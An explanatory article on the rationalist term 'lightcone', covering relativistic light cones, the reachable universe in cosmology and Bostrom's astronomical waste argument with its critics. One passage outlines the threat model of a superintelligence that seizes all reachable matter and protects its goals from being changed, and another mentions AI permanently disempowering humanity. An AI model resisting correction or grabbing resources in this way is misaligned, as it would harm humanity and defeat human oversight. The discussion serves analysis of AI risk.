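# "Lightcone": the rationalist word for the reachable future universe

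## What a light cone is, and what "the lightcone" came to mean

In the rationalist community, "the lightcone" means all the matter and time that humanity, or the AI systems it builds, could ever reach. People who use the word treat this region as something a civilisation can secure and put to good use, or lose.

The rationalist community formed around LessWrong, an online forum for improving human reasoning that began with the writings of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its members have long worried about making powerful AI safe. Many of them also belong to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good, then give money or choose careers accordingly. The word "lightcone" also circulates in TPOT ("this part of Twitter"), a loose network of accounts whose posts sometimes mix earnest reflection with joking. In *Rational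 Magic*, published in The New Atlantis, Tara Isabella Burton traces TPOT to rationalists and effective altruists who grew disillusioned.

All of them took the word from physics, where a light cone is a region with an exact boundary set by the speed of light. The physics term doesn't imply that anyone owns the region or could lose it.

### The light cone in flat spacetime

In relativity, an event is a point in space at one moment, such as the location of a star at midnight tonight. A spacetime diagram is a graph of events, with location on the horizontal axis and time on the vertical axis. John Norton builds one in *Spacetime*, a chapter of his University of Pittsburgh course notes, by stacking snapshots of space, each a little later than the one below. A body at rest stays at the same spot in every snapshot, so it traces a vertical line. A moving body traces a line that leans more the faster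 the body goes. Physicists usually scale the axes so that light's path leans at 45 degrees, for example by measuring time in years and distance in light years.

A flash of light at some event spreads out in a sphere whose radius grows at the speed of light, c. The usual picture drops one dimension of space to make room for a time axis, so the sphere becomes a growing circle. Stacked along the time axis, the circles form a cone with the flash at its tip. A second cone opens downwards from the same tip, and its circles show light closing in on the event from all sides. Both cones mark the paths that light would take, and Norton remarks that spacetime has them even in the dark.

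The cones matter because, as far as anyone knows, no object or signal outruns light. The future light cone of an event is therefore every event that something setting out from it could reach, and the past light cone is every event from which something could have arrived. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, glosses the pair in terms of action and observation: the future cone holds whatever the event can affect, the past cone whatever an observer there could in principle see. (Some physicists keep "light cone" for the surface alone, the paths of the light itself. The sense that passed to LessWrong takes in the interior as well.)

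Flat spacetime is the setting of special relativity, which leaves out gravity and the expansion of space. In it the condition for belonging to the future cone is very short. Put here and now at the origin. An event at distance x from here, at a time t after now, lies in our future light cone if

x ≤ ct

and an event at a time t before now lies in our past light cone under the same condition. With years and light years as the units, c equals 1, and an event lies inside the cone as long as the number of light years is no greater than the number of years.

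We cannot influence an event one year from now on a star 4.2 light years away, because no message sent today could arrive in time. We can influence an event there five years from now. A radio signal sent today would arrive with almost ten months to spare, and a ship would make it if it averaged 84 per cent of the speed of light. Similarly, light from a flare on the star five years ago has already reached us, but light from a flare one year ago has not. So for 8.4 years of the star's history, half of it behind us and half ahead, events there can neither affect us here and now nor be affected by what we do here and now. Norton calls the region outside both cones "elsewhere".

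Newton's physics had no light cones. In his theory, gravity acts instantly over any distance, so if the Sun vanished, people on Earth would know immediately, and we could influence an event anywhere in the universe a second from now. The part of the future we can affect is smaller than the whole future only if influence has a finite top speed.

### Minkowski's lecture

The cones come from Hermann Minkowski, a mathematician who had taught Einstein. He presented them in a lecture at Cologne on 21 September 1908. Minkowski, in *Space and Time*, takes an arbitrary event O as the origin and writes down the surface

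c²t² − x² − y² − z² = 0

where x, y and z are now the three coordinates of space. This surface falls into two parts. One consists of the points that "send light to O" and the other of those that "receive light from O".

Minkowski called the two parts of what is now called the light cone *Vorkegel* and *Nachkegel*, roughly "before-cone" and "after-cone". Fritz Lewertoff and Vesselin Petkov translate these as "past lightcone" and "future lightcone", because physicists now use those terms. Edward Carus, in the translation titled *Time and Space*, instead makes the *Vorkegel* the future cone. The lecture shows that this is wrong, since Minkowski calls the region inside the *Vorkegel* "this side of O" and later states that every point on this side of O is earlier than O. Carus translates both remarks faithfully, so the "future" cone in his version contains past events. Einstein, in his *Princeton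 Lectures*, called the two parts the "upper" and "lower" halves of the cone.

Minkowski also pointed out that observers moving relative to one another agree on the cones, because the quantity c²t² − x² − y² − z² is the same for all of them. The later, looser use of the word depends on this agreement. The observers disagree about distances and durations, and they can even disagree about whether an event in the region between the two cones comes before O, after O or at the same time. But an event inside the future cone of O is later than O for all of them.

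For the event at the star five years from now, the quantity is 25 − 17.64, or 7.36. It is positive, and its square root, about 2.7, is the number of years a clock on the ship would record during the crossing. For the event one year from now, the quantity is 1 − 17.64, which is negative, so no clock could make that trip. What a given event can affect therefore does not depend on the observer.

### From a region to a prize

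The community's word has no official definition. LessWrong's short list of jargon has entries for "FOOM" (an intelligence explosion) and "paperclip maximizer" but none for "lightcone", so a newcomer has to infer the meaning from use, or from entries on the related term "cosmic endowment" on LessWrong and neighbouring sites. The one-word spelling doesn't distinguish the community's sense from the physical one, because Lewertoff and Petkov also use it for the physical concept, as does the physics glossary that contains PBS's *Future lightcone*. Two similar-sounding technical terms are unrelated to the community's word. John Wentworth's "lightcone theorem" is a result about how far influence spreads between the variables of a probabilistic model. Michael Levin's "cognitive light cone", from *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019), is the stretch of space and time within which an organism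 can take measurements and act.

The meaning changed in three ways between Minkowski's light cone and the lightcone of LessWrong. The most obvious is that a term for a region of events came to mean a supply of stars, matter and usable energy. The wiki on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, equates the cosmic endowment with the "stock of physical resources" now accessible to humanity. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Cosmic endowment*, defines it as the stars that probes from Earth could reach, and measures the region by its usefulness when he describes their matter and energy as potentially available "to be transformed into life and fun".

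A light cone is made of events, so listing the things inside it requires a rule that the word "lightcone" leaves unstated. The star in the example is only partly inside our future cone, because its next 4.2 years are outside and everything after that is inside. An inventory needs a rule for such cases, such as counting a star if a probe could get there while it still shines. LessWrong's *Cosmic endowment* assumes, as a round figure, that a star lasts a billion years, so for a nearby star the loss of 4.2 years hardly matters. On the same assumption, a star a billion light years away would burn out before anyone arrived. The time a star has left is therefore part of the resource, and an inventory that lists only stars omits it.

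To count as a stock, the lightcone must also be finite. In flat spacetime it isn't, because the cone widens forever and any place at distance x falls inside it after a time x/c, however large x is. The lightcone is finite only because real spacetime is not flat, and space is expanding at an accelerating rate that carries most galaxies permanently out of reach. People who speak of the lightcone as a fixed quantity of matter therefore rely far more on modern cosmology than on the light cone of 1908.

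People on LessWrong also say "our lightcone", although in physics each event has its own light cone, regardless of who or what is there. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs the forum, tells donors that humanity's future could span billions of galaxies and reach far into ["our future light cone"]. Calling it "ours" is nearly accurate, because light crosses the diameter of the Earth in about four hundredths of a second, so everybody alive at this moment has almost the same future light cone.

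But ownership usually also means being able to keep others out, which a light cone doesn't make possible. Ord points out that in flat spacetime the future cones of any two events overlap, starting from the first place and moment at which signals from both could meet. If there is a civilisation around another star, any galaxy in the overlap between its future cone and ours is within reach of both. On Earth, two governments or companies that want opposite things from the future have practically the same cone, and nothing in the geometry favours either one's claim. Calling the cone "ours" assumes a single group with a common purpose, and whether humanity is such a group is a political question.

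In the last change of meaning, which came with talk of rivalry, the lightcone went from something people could affect to something they could win or lose. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Varieties of doom* wrote that one risk of pausing AI development was that another civilisation would build AI and "seize the lightcone". The commenter meant taking control of the matter inside the light cone. Nobody could seize the light cone itself, because its boundary depends only on where and when the present moment is, and no later conquest can move it.

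Controlling a distant region takes much more than influencing it. In the physicist's sense, one photon is enough to affect a distant event. Ord's example is today's television broadcasts, which will keep travelling outwards along the surface of our future light cone, although they may become too faint and stretched for anyone to detect. To win a star in the community's sense, a civilisation has to get machinery to it, at less than the speed of light, and then keep the use of it against anyone else who arrives. The winnable region is therefore smaller than the cone, and how much smaller depends on engineering and on competition from other civilisations.

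The idea of losing the lightcone differs even more from the physics. On its fundraising page, Lightcone Infrastructure warns that humanity might not survive the century. If it didn't survive, the future light cone of the present moment would still contain the same stars, burning at the same rate. But in the community's sense the lightcone would be lost, or at least lost to us, because nobody from Earth would be left to do anything with it.

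## How much of the universe can be reached

A flash of light that left Earth today and travelled forever could reach only places that are now within about 16.5 billion light years. Ord calls this region the affectable universe. His figure comes from ΛCDM ("lambda-CDM"), the standard model of cosmology, in which space expands at an accelerating rate because it contains dark energy of constant density. If the model is right, the lightcone, as LessWrong uses the word, can't be larger than this region.

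### Why the cone stops widening

Because space is expanding, the distance to a remote galaxy grows over time. Cosmologists therefore use comoving distance, which is the ordinary distance divided by the scale factor a(t), the size of space at time t relative to its size today. A galaxy now 10 billion light years away will be 20 billion light years away when space has doubled in size, but its comoving distance will still be 10 billion light years.

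Light always passes through the space around it at one light year per year. Once space has doubled, though, a light year of space is only half a comoving light year, so light crosses the grid at half its present rate. The comoving distance it covers from now on is

c ∫ dt / a(t)

added up from today into the infinite future. Whether this total is finite depends on how fast a(t) grows. In ΛCDM the growth becomes exponential in the long run, with lengths doubling every 12 billion years. Suppose space had already settled into that rhythm. Light would cover about 8.7 billion comoving light years in the first 12 billion years, 4.3 billion in the next 12 billion and 2.2 billion in the 12 billion after that, and the total would never pass 17.3 billion. The actual limit is slightly lower, at 16.5 billion, because space is currently expanding at a faster percentage rate than it eventually will.

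Ord also gets the number by subtraction. Over the whole history of the universe, from the Big Bang onwards, a ray of light can cover at most 62.9 billion comoving light years. Light from the Big Bang has covered 46.4 billion of them so far, which makes 46.4 billion light years the radius of the observable universe, the part of space from which a signal could have reached us by now. A ray arriving here today has the rest of its journey still to make:

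62.9 − 46.4 = 16.5

The affectable universe shrinks as the observable universe grows. The two were the same size when the universe was about 4.1 billion years old.

The calculation needs only five inputs, all of which astronomers have measured: the present rate of expansion, the present densities of matter, radiation and dark energy, and the curvature of space. Astronomers can also check the figure of 46.4 billion light-years against observation, because it depends on how space expanded in the past. The figures of 62.9 and 16.5 billion light-years also depend on dark energy staying constant forever, which nobody can measure.

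### What the region contains

The affectable universe makes up about 4.5 per cent of the observable universe by volume. Ord estimates that it holds 20 billion of the observable universe's 400 billion galaxies, and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. These counts are less certain than the radius because astronomers may have missed many small, faint galaxies. It is even less certain how much of the matter anyone could use, since about 98 per cent of it is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to handle, or gas spread extremely thinly between the galaxies.

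Telescopes show many galaxies that are already out of reach. The boundary lies at a redshift of about 1.8, where the light we receive has stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most galaxies in pictures such as the Hubble Deep Field are beyond it, and we will never see them as they are today. Cosmologists call this boundary the event horizon and usually define it as the greatest distance from which light emitted now could ever reach us. It is also the greatest distance that light leaving here now could ever reach, because light takes the same time to travel in either direction.

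Some galaxies inside the boundary are receding from us faster than light. Recession speed rises with distance and passes the speed of light at 14.4 billion light years, which people often mistake for the limit of our reach. Suppose we sent a beam of light today towards a galaxy 15 billion light years away. At first, the beam's distance from the galaxy in ordinary light years would grow, because the space between them is expanding so quickly. But the beam would keep passing other galaxies on its way, so its comoving distance from the target would always shrink. It can cover 16.5 billion comoving light years, so it would eventually reach the galaxy. About a third of the affectable universe, by volume, lies between 14.4 and 16.5 billion light years away.

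Much of the region can be reached only on a one-way trip. A probe that goes further than about 8.2 billion light years can never return, and neither can any signal it sends from there. Only about 2 billion galaxies are close enough for a round trip. A civilisation that settled the whole affectable universe could not stay in contact as a single society, which is a problem for the idea of a lightcone under one government or one plan.

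### Slower ships and later departures

A craft that travels at a constant fraction of the speed of light can cover that fraction of the distance light can, and the volume it can reach is proportional to the cube of that distance. At half the speed of light it can reach an eighth of the galaxies that light can reach, or 2.5 billion. At a tenth it can reach a thousandth, or 20 million. A craft slower than about 0.2 per cent of the speed of light, as every spacecraft so far has been, may never escape the Milky Way.

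Constant speed is a strong assumption. The expansion of space gradually slows a coasting craft relative to the galaxies it passes, so to keep up its speed it would have to fire its engines again or travel in many shorter hops. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg 2013) calculates how far probes get if they are launched once and left to coast. A probe launched at half the speed of light gets about 4 billion light years, roughly half of what Ord's rule allows. Speed matters far more for coasting probes than for craft that hold a constant speed. Cutting the launch speed from 99 to 50 per cent of the speed of light reduces the number of galaxies within reach from 4.13 billion to 116 million, a factor of 36, where the cube rule would give a factor of about 8.

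Braking sets a further limit, because a probe has to carry the fuel to stop. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a 30-gram payload that can build copies of itself from an asteroid. To stop it from half the speed of light, a fission rocket would need a launch mass of about 31 tonnes. From 99 per cent of light speed, a fission rocket would need more mass than Jupiter has, so they assume antimatter engines for that speed. They also propose taking Mercury apart to build solar collectors. Six hours of the Sun's output would then be enough to send fusion-powered probes to every galaxy they could reach. If the payload weighed 500 tonnes instead, the launches would take 11,400 years of the Sun's output. These designs are consistent with known physics, but nobody has built any of them.

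Delay costs surprisingly little by comparison. Each year the radius of the affectable universe shrinks by about one light year, and about three galaxies slip out of reach. That is one part in 5 billion of the total. Ord gives the losses for longer delays:

| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
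| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but the Local Group |

The Local Group is our galaxy and 54 others. Gravity holds it together against the expansion of the universe, so it stays within reach however long we wait. In simulations, it becomes isolated between 100 and 175 billion years from now, and Ord estimates 150 billion.

The proportions also hold for slower craft, down to about 2 per cent of the speed of light. So travelling at half the speed of light instead of close to it loses more galaxies than waiting 10 billion years. Ord concludes that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made the ships faster by one part in 5 billion, or raised the chance of surviving until launch by as much. Nick Bostrom had centred his argument about astronomical waste on this trade-off between delay and risk.

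Travellers would still find stars burning when they arrived, although LessWrong's round figure of a billion years per star suggests otherwise. At any constant speed, they could get to half of the galaxies within their reach in 30 billion years and to 99 per cent in 100 billion. The smallest stars burn for trillions of years, and new ones will still be forming.

### If dark energy is not constant

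In 1998 two teams of astronomers who had observed exploding stars announced that some repellent force was driving the universe apart (Quanta Magazine, *What Makes Up the Cosmos?*, 2026). Astronomers have observed the expansion accelerating, but the claim that it will accelerate forever is an extrapolation, and results published since 2024 have made that claim less secure.

Physicists describe dark energy by a number w, its pressure divided by its energy density. Constant dark energy has w = −1. If w stayed between −1 and −1/3, the expansion would still accelerate and our reach would still be finite. If it stayed between −1/3 and 0, the expansion would not accelerate, and a ray of light would keep passing new galaxies forever. If it stayed below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms in a "Big Rip".

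The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) tests for changes in w by mapping galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left a characteristic spacing in how galaxies cluster. Cosmologists can calculate the true length of this spacing, so its apparent size on the sky shows how far away the galaxies are. *DESI DR2 Results II* (2025) reports distances measured this way from more than 14 million galaxies and quasars. These distances alone are a good fit for constant dark energy. When the DESI team added data from the cosmic microwave background (the afterglow of the Big Bang) and supernovae (exploding stars), varying dark energy fitted better, by between 2.8σ and 4.2σ depending on the supernova catalogue. A 3σ result would occur by chance about once in 370 tries, and physicists conventionally wait for 5σ before announcing a discovery.

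The stronger figures have since come down. Lahav and Shah (2026), in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, attribute a fall to between 3.2σ and 3.4σ to better calibration of the exploding stars. They add that 3.2σ here amounts to odds of only about five to one in favour of varying dark energy, and they return the old Scottish verdict of "Not Proven". Other analyses from 2026 land in the same area:

- Forero-Sánchez, Novell-Masot and colleagues (2026), in *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO*, used an extra statistic of galaxy clustering. It weakened the case somewhat, to 3.1σ with all the data combined.
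- *Supernovae Unite* (2026) merges two catalogues into one of 2,884 exploding stars and gives 3.3σ, but only a weak preference by Bayesian methods.
- Mukherjee and More (2026), in *Probing Dynamical Dark Energy with Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic Shear*, left out the microwave background and found 2.4σ.

These analyses share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

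In the varying model that Lahav and Shah use as an illustration, dark energy fades, matter dominates the universe again in about 6 billion years, and the expansion slows down. If it kept slowing, there would be no event horizon, and 16.5 billion light years would no longer be the limit of what can be reached. *Relaxation Dark Energy* (2026) derives the absence of a horizon for its own model. When matter dominates, a(t) grows as t^(2/3), so the comoving distance that light covers grows as t^(1/3), without limit. Going twice as far takes about eight times as long, though, and Ord warns that most matter may have decayed before anyone arrived.

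It would be rash to count on this, because the formula behind the illustration is a curve that cosmologists fitted to the past. The curve also makes w lower than −1 for part of that past, which the simplest physical theories do not allow. Other theories that fit similar data lead to quite different futures. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) examines one in which the data gave a 93.8 per cent preference for a transition that may end with the universe collapsing. Lahav and Shah think a collapse is unlikely on present evidence. They expect the Vera Rubin Observatory's survey of exploding stars to settle whether dark energy varies, probably after about three years of observations, if the best estimates don't change much before then.

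### If somebody else is already out there

A civilisation might not have unlimited resources even in a universe without a horizon. Ord argues that in a large enough universe, an expanding civilisation would eventually run into others on every side, however rare they are. Because our universe does have a horizon, a civilisation that starts out now can compete with us for a galaxy only if it is within 33 billion light years of us, twice the radius of the affectable universe.

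Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, tried to estimate how soon such a meeting would come. They assume that evolution has to pass several very unlikely steps to produce a civilisation. The chance of passing n such steps within a time T grows as Tⁿ. With six steps, their middle estimate, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Most stars outlive the Sun, some by a factor of about two thousand, so most civilisations should appear long after today, and humanity looks oddly early.

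"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" proposes that "grabby" civilisations, which expand fast and visibly change whatever they take over, will soon fill the universe. Civilisations like ours appear early because they can only evolve while there is still empty space. The paper estimates that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years, and that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even 30 million is only 0.15 per cent of the 20 billion galaxies Ord estimates we could reach. If the model is right, rivals would stop us long before the expansion of space did, and whether dark energy is constant would make little difference to our share.

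Hanson and colleagues fit each of the model's three parameters to something observed. They take the number of hard steps from the timing of life's history on Earth. They estimate the rate at which grabby civilisations appear by assuming that humanity's date is typical for the start of such a civilisation, so the estimate rests on a single case. The puzzle also depends on whether small, long-lived stars can support advanced life. If no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, humans would still be in roughly the earliest tenth of civilisations, which is early but not very surprising.

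"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" infers that grabby civilisations expand quickly, because nobody has seen one. A slow one would be visible as a large altered region in the sky, whereas one expanding at close to the speed of light would arrive soon after its first light did. But the sky would look just as empty if no such civilisations were within reach.

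## What is said to be at stake: the astronomical waste argument

It takes a moral argument to show that leaving the reachable galaxies empty would be a loss, and most talk of the lightcone relies on the one the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He observed that stars are burning with nobody around to use their energy, and that an advanced civilisation could use it to support people living happy lives. He concluded that every year before such a civilisation spreads, happy lives that could have been lived are lost.

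### Counting the missing lives

Bostrom began with an estimate by Milan Ćirković, who used the rate at which entropy rises in our supercluster to calculate a loss of at least 10⁴⁶ lives per century. Bostrom thought this a poor lower bound because it assumes that a civilisation could use all the wasted energy, which no known technology comes close to doing.

He preferred to count stars. The Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies to which ours belongs, has about 10¹³ of them. With advanced nanotechnology, a planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. The supercluster could therefore run

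10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

human minds at once. If each of them lives for a century, every century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second.

These people would be computer simulations, which count as people only if a program that works the way a brain does would also be conscious. The EA Forum's wiki entry *Astronomical waste* spells out this assumption. Bostrom also made a second estimate that doesn't need this assumption. If an average star could support 10¹⁰ biological humans, slightly more than now live on Earth, the supercluster could hold 10²³ of them, and each second of delay would mean over 10¹³ fewer lives. The two estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁵, but Bostrom cared only that both are huge.

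Both also cover only one supercluster. Ord estimates that the whole affectable universe contains at least a hundred million times as many stars. Bostrom left the rest out because one supercluster was enough to make his point, and because another civilisation is more likely to have settled parts of a larger region before we arrive.

### Why Bostrom put safety before speed

Bostrom concluded that ensuring a civilisation spreads at all matters more than hurrying, even if a second's delay loses 10²⁹ lives, because never spreading would lose far more lives than arriving late.

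If the supercluster stays usable for a billion years, or 10 million centuries, it could support 10⁴⁵ lives at 10³⁸ lives per century. Raising the chance of reaching that future by one percentage point adds a hundredth of that on average, or 10⁴³ lives. A delay would have to last 100,000 centuries, or 10 million years, to lose as many. This is the basis for Bostrom's claim that one percentage point less existential risk is worth a delay of over 10 million years. He defines existential risk as the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

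The number of lives per century cancels out of this comparison, so the result is the same for biological and simulated people. It depends on how long the resources last. Ord's figures for the galaxies lost to delay strengthen the case for patience by a factor of about five.

Bostrom summarised his advice to utilitarians as "Minimize existential risk!" This favours going slowly only if delay lowers the total risk, since a civilisation is still exposed to wars and pandemics while it waits.

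### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that value adds up across people, so that a happy life counts just as much when trillions of others already exist. It also assumes that a happy life in a billion years counts about as much as one today, and that the future lives would be worth living. Bostrom considers this last assumption modest, since most people think present lives are worth living and a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could presumably provide decent conditions.

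The argument also applies to people who value things other than pleasure, such as friendship, noble character or the appreciation of beauty, as long as they think more of these is better. Bostrom allows that some goods, such as diversity, may not keep increasing as the population grows, provided that a significant part of what matters does.

He thinks the argument can also tolerate some discounting of the future. The stakes might stay large, but even light discounting greatly changes the trade-off between risk and delay. If value counts for 0.1 per cent less each year, a ten-year delay loses about 1 per cent of the total. One percentage point of risk is then worth ten years of delay instead of 10 million.

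### If only existing people count

Bostrom found that speed matters more on a person-affecting view, which holds that our duties are to people who exist or will exist anyway, so failing to create happy people is no loss. On this view, the harm of sudden extinction in 2003 would have been the loss of about 40 years from each of six billion lives. Bostrom put that harm in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, and concluded that preventing extinction would be very important but would not override everything else.

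The stakes become astronomical again if people alive now might live long enough to enjoy the settled universe. Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs, such as a cure for ageing, below 1 per cent. But people who hope to live that long have a reason to hurry, because they could die of old age first.

He returned to this case 23 years later. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that with medicine developed by a superintelligence they would have 1,400, the life expectancy of someone who kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it carries a risk x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

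(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Bostrom also calculates how long to wait before launching while safety research lowers the risk. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the simplest version of his model recommends launching when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. Another year of research would cut the risk by almost two percentage points, which by his 2003 reasoning would justify a delay of nearly 20 million years. The difference comes mainly from whom each calculation counts rather than from any change of mind about AI.

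More elaborate versions of the model mostly favour developing the technology quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He leaves the interests of possible future people for later work and says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Olle Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

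### How "waste" came to mean failure

Bostrom originally used "astronomical waste" to mean the value lost while settlement of the universe is delayed. This loss is already happening, and he thought we should accept a great deal of it for the sake of safety. Later writers often use the phrase for what would be lost if humanity never settled the universe or settled it badly. The EA Forum entry collects examples. Carl Shulman wrote in 2012 of the expected astronomical waste if an asteroid made humanity extinct, and Siebe Rozendal wrote in 2019 that extinction would be an "astronomical waste".

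The phrase "astronomical waste" therefore now covers both sides of Bostrom's comparison. Preventing it in the 2003 sense calls for speeding up, while preventing it in the later sense usually calls for putting safety first. The entry suggests "astronomical stakes" for the later sense.

Flawed expansion is the main worry about AI. Unlike an asteroid, an AI that killed everyone might go on to use all the stars. The argument that AI will decide the fate of the whole lightcone is roughly this. A superintelligence would be better than any human institution at achieving its aims. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more matter and energy, so it would spread as far as physics and other civilisations allowed. It would also protect its aims from being changed, so the goals it started with would determine what happened in every galaxy it reached. If those goals were wrong, it might fill the galaxies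 with something worthless. But never building it would also be a great loss, because a superintelligence with good goals could do far more with each star than humans could unaided.

Even some of the strongest opponents of building superintelligence soon seem to accept that last point. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but Bostrom notes that they appear to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

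Each step in the argument is a prediction about machines that don't exist yet. If several AIs with different goals had to share power, launching any one of them would not settle the whole future. The outcome could also fall between full success and extinction. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a post on LessWrong, argues that AIs may well care slightly about human welfare, in which case people would survive and live well on a tiny part of the cosmic endowment. For anyone who counts all possible future people, that would be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would lose nearly all of its potential. On a person-affecting view, it might be close to the best available result.

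### How good a surviving future would be

Bostrom's calculation treats every future in which humanity settles the supercluster as the same outcome. In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought, William MacAskill argues that futures in which humanity survives could differ enormously in value, so a civilisation could settle every galaxy within reach and still waste most of them.

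He splits the expected value of the future into two factors. "Surviving" is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, whether from extinction or a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. "Flourishing" is how good the future will be if we avoid that loss, as a share of the best future we could feasibly achieve. For illustration, he sets Surviving at 80 per cent and Flourishing at 10 per cent, which is close to what he believes.

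On those numbers, making survival certain would add 20 per cent of 10 per cent, or 2 per cent of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80 per cent of 90 per cent, or 72 per cent, 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing every threat to survival.

The comparison depends heavily on the 10 per cent figure. If Flourishing were 90 per cent, making survival certain would add 18 per cent and perfecting the surviving futures only 8. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse defend a low figure by arguing that the best futures are a narrow target that future people probably won't home in on. Even a society without today's obvious faults and with plenty of everything we now want might fall far short. But MacAskill also says we should assume we have almost no idea what the best futures look like, which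 makes it hard to estimate what share of their value we are likely to get.

It is also unclear what anyone could do now to raise Flourishing. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his view, so he ranks the two kinds of work as roughly equal priorities instead of applying the factor of 36. His suggestions include preventing small groups from seizing power, giving AI good values as well as making it obedient, and deciding carefully who gets to use resources in space.

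### Thorstad's arithmetic

The philosopher David Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that more happy lives are better, and disputes the sums. In *High risk, low reward* he starts from a model of Ord's in which every century of human life has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) / r

If the risk of extinction, r, is 20 per cent in every century, the expected value of the future is only four centuries' worth. Removing all of this century's risk adds exactly one more century's worth, whatever r is, because a higher r means there is more danger to remove but also makes the survivors likely to die out sooner. So people who believe that the danger is high can't assume that getting through this century secures billions of years.

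Growth helps less than one might expect. Suppose the value of each century grows with the square of time as humanity expands. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 49,950 centuries like the present one if the risk per century is 0.2 per cent, but only 4.5 if it is 20 per cent. Bostrom's supercluster is tens of millions of light years across, and settling it would take at least hundreds of thousands of centuries. At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the chance of surviving even 200 centuries is less than one in 10¹⁹.

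Bostrom claimed in 2013 that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives, since Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ more lives over the next billion years. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that this reduction is larger than it sounds, because humanity would have to keep the risk below about two in a million in every century to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting a billion years. Another estimate, of 10³⁶ future lives in the Milky Way, falls to 4 × 10²⁵ when Thorstad includes a 20 per cent risk per century.

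He also doubts that people would fill the space. Birth rates have fallen as countries have grown richer, and if they settle at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, according to one projection. Even settlers who wanted to fill the galaxy might need a thousand years to develop each planet before moving on to the next star, five light years away, which would limit their advance to 0.5 per cent of the speed of light.

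Thorstad accepts that the stakes could still be astronomical if we live in a "time of perils", a short dangerous period followed by lasting safety. If the risk per century is 20 per cent for two centuries and 0.01 per cent afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth three centuries. He finds the usual reasons for expecting safety unconvincing, such as the hope that humanity will grow wiser. However, he sets aside the suggestion that AI could end the dangerous period, which is the possibility people who talk about the lightcone care about most.

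*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply on the EA Forum, focuses on this gap. Nuclear war is a danger for as long as the weapons exist, but the arrival of superintelligence is a one-time danger, and a friendly superintelligence might permanently suppress the others. The reply estimates a 5 or 10 per cent chance that something will secure our long-term survival.

That is enough to change the result. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that the risk stays at 20 per cent forever, and a 5 per cent chance that two dangerous centuries are followed by 10 million safe ones. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 8,000 centuries, nearly all of them from the 5 per cent scenario. Thorstad's models show that the stakes depend on the chance of lasting safety, but not that this chance is negligible. The 5 per cent figure is one writer's subjective judgement, as the writer admitted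 when a commenter asked why it wasn't 0.5 or 50.

### Small chances of vast value

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies using a much lower probability. It argues that if there is even a 0.01 per cent chance of a future with 10⁵² happy people, the expected number is 10⁴⁸, and corrections that divide this by a hundred or so make no practical difference.

Many philosophers distrust this kind of reasoning, in which a tiny chance of an enormous gain outweighs a nearly certain good. They call it fanaticism. In the St Petersburg game, a standard illustration, someone tosses a coin until it lands tails, and the prize doubles with every toss. The expected prize is infinite, so a strict maximiser of expected value would give up any finite amount to play, even though seven games in eight pay 8 units or less.

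*Contra Thorstad* accepts fanaticism and adds that any chance of creating infinite value would settle the matter. A commenter pointed out that if one action has some chance of leading to infinite value, so does every other action, and expected value can no longer rank them. Thorstad notes in *High risk, low reward* that infinite value may be out of reach anyway, because our future light cone contains only a finite amount of space, which is true if dark energy stays constant.

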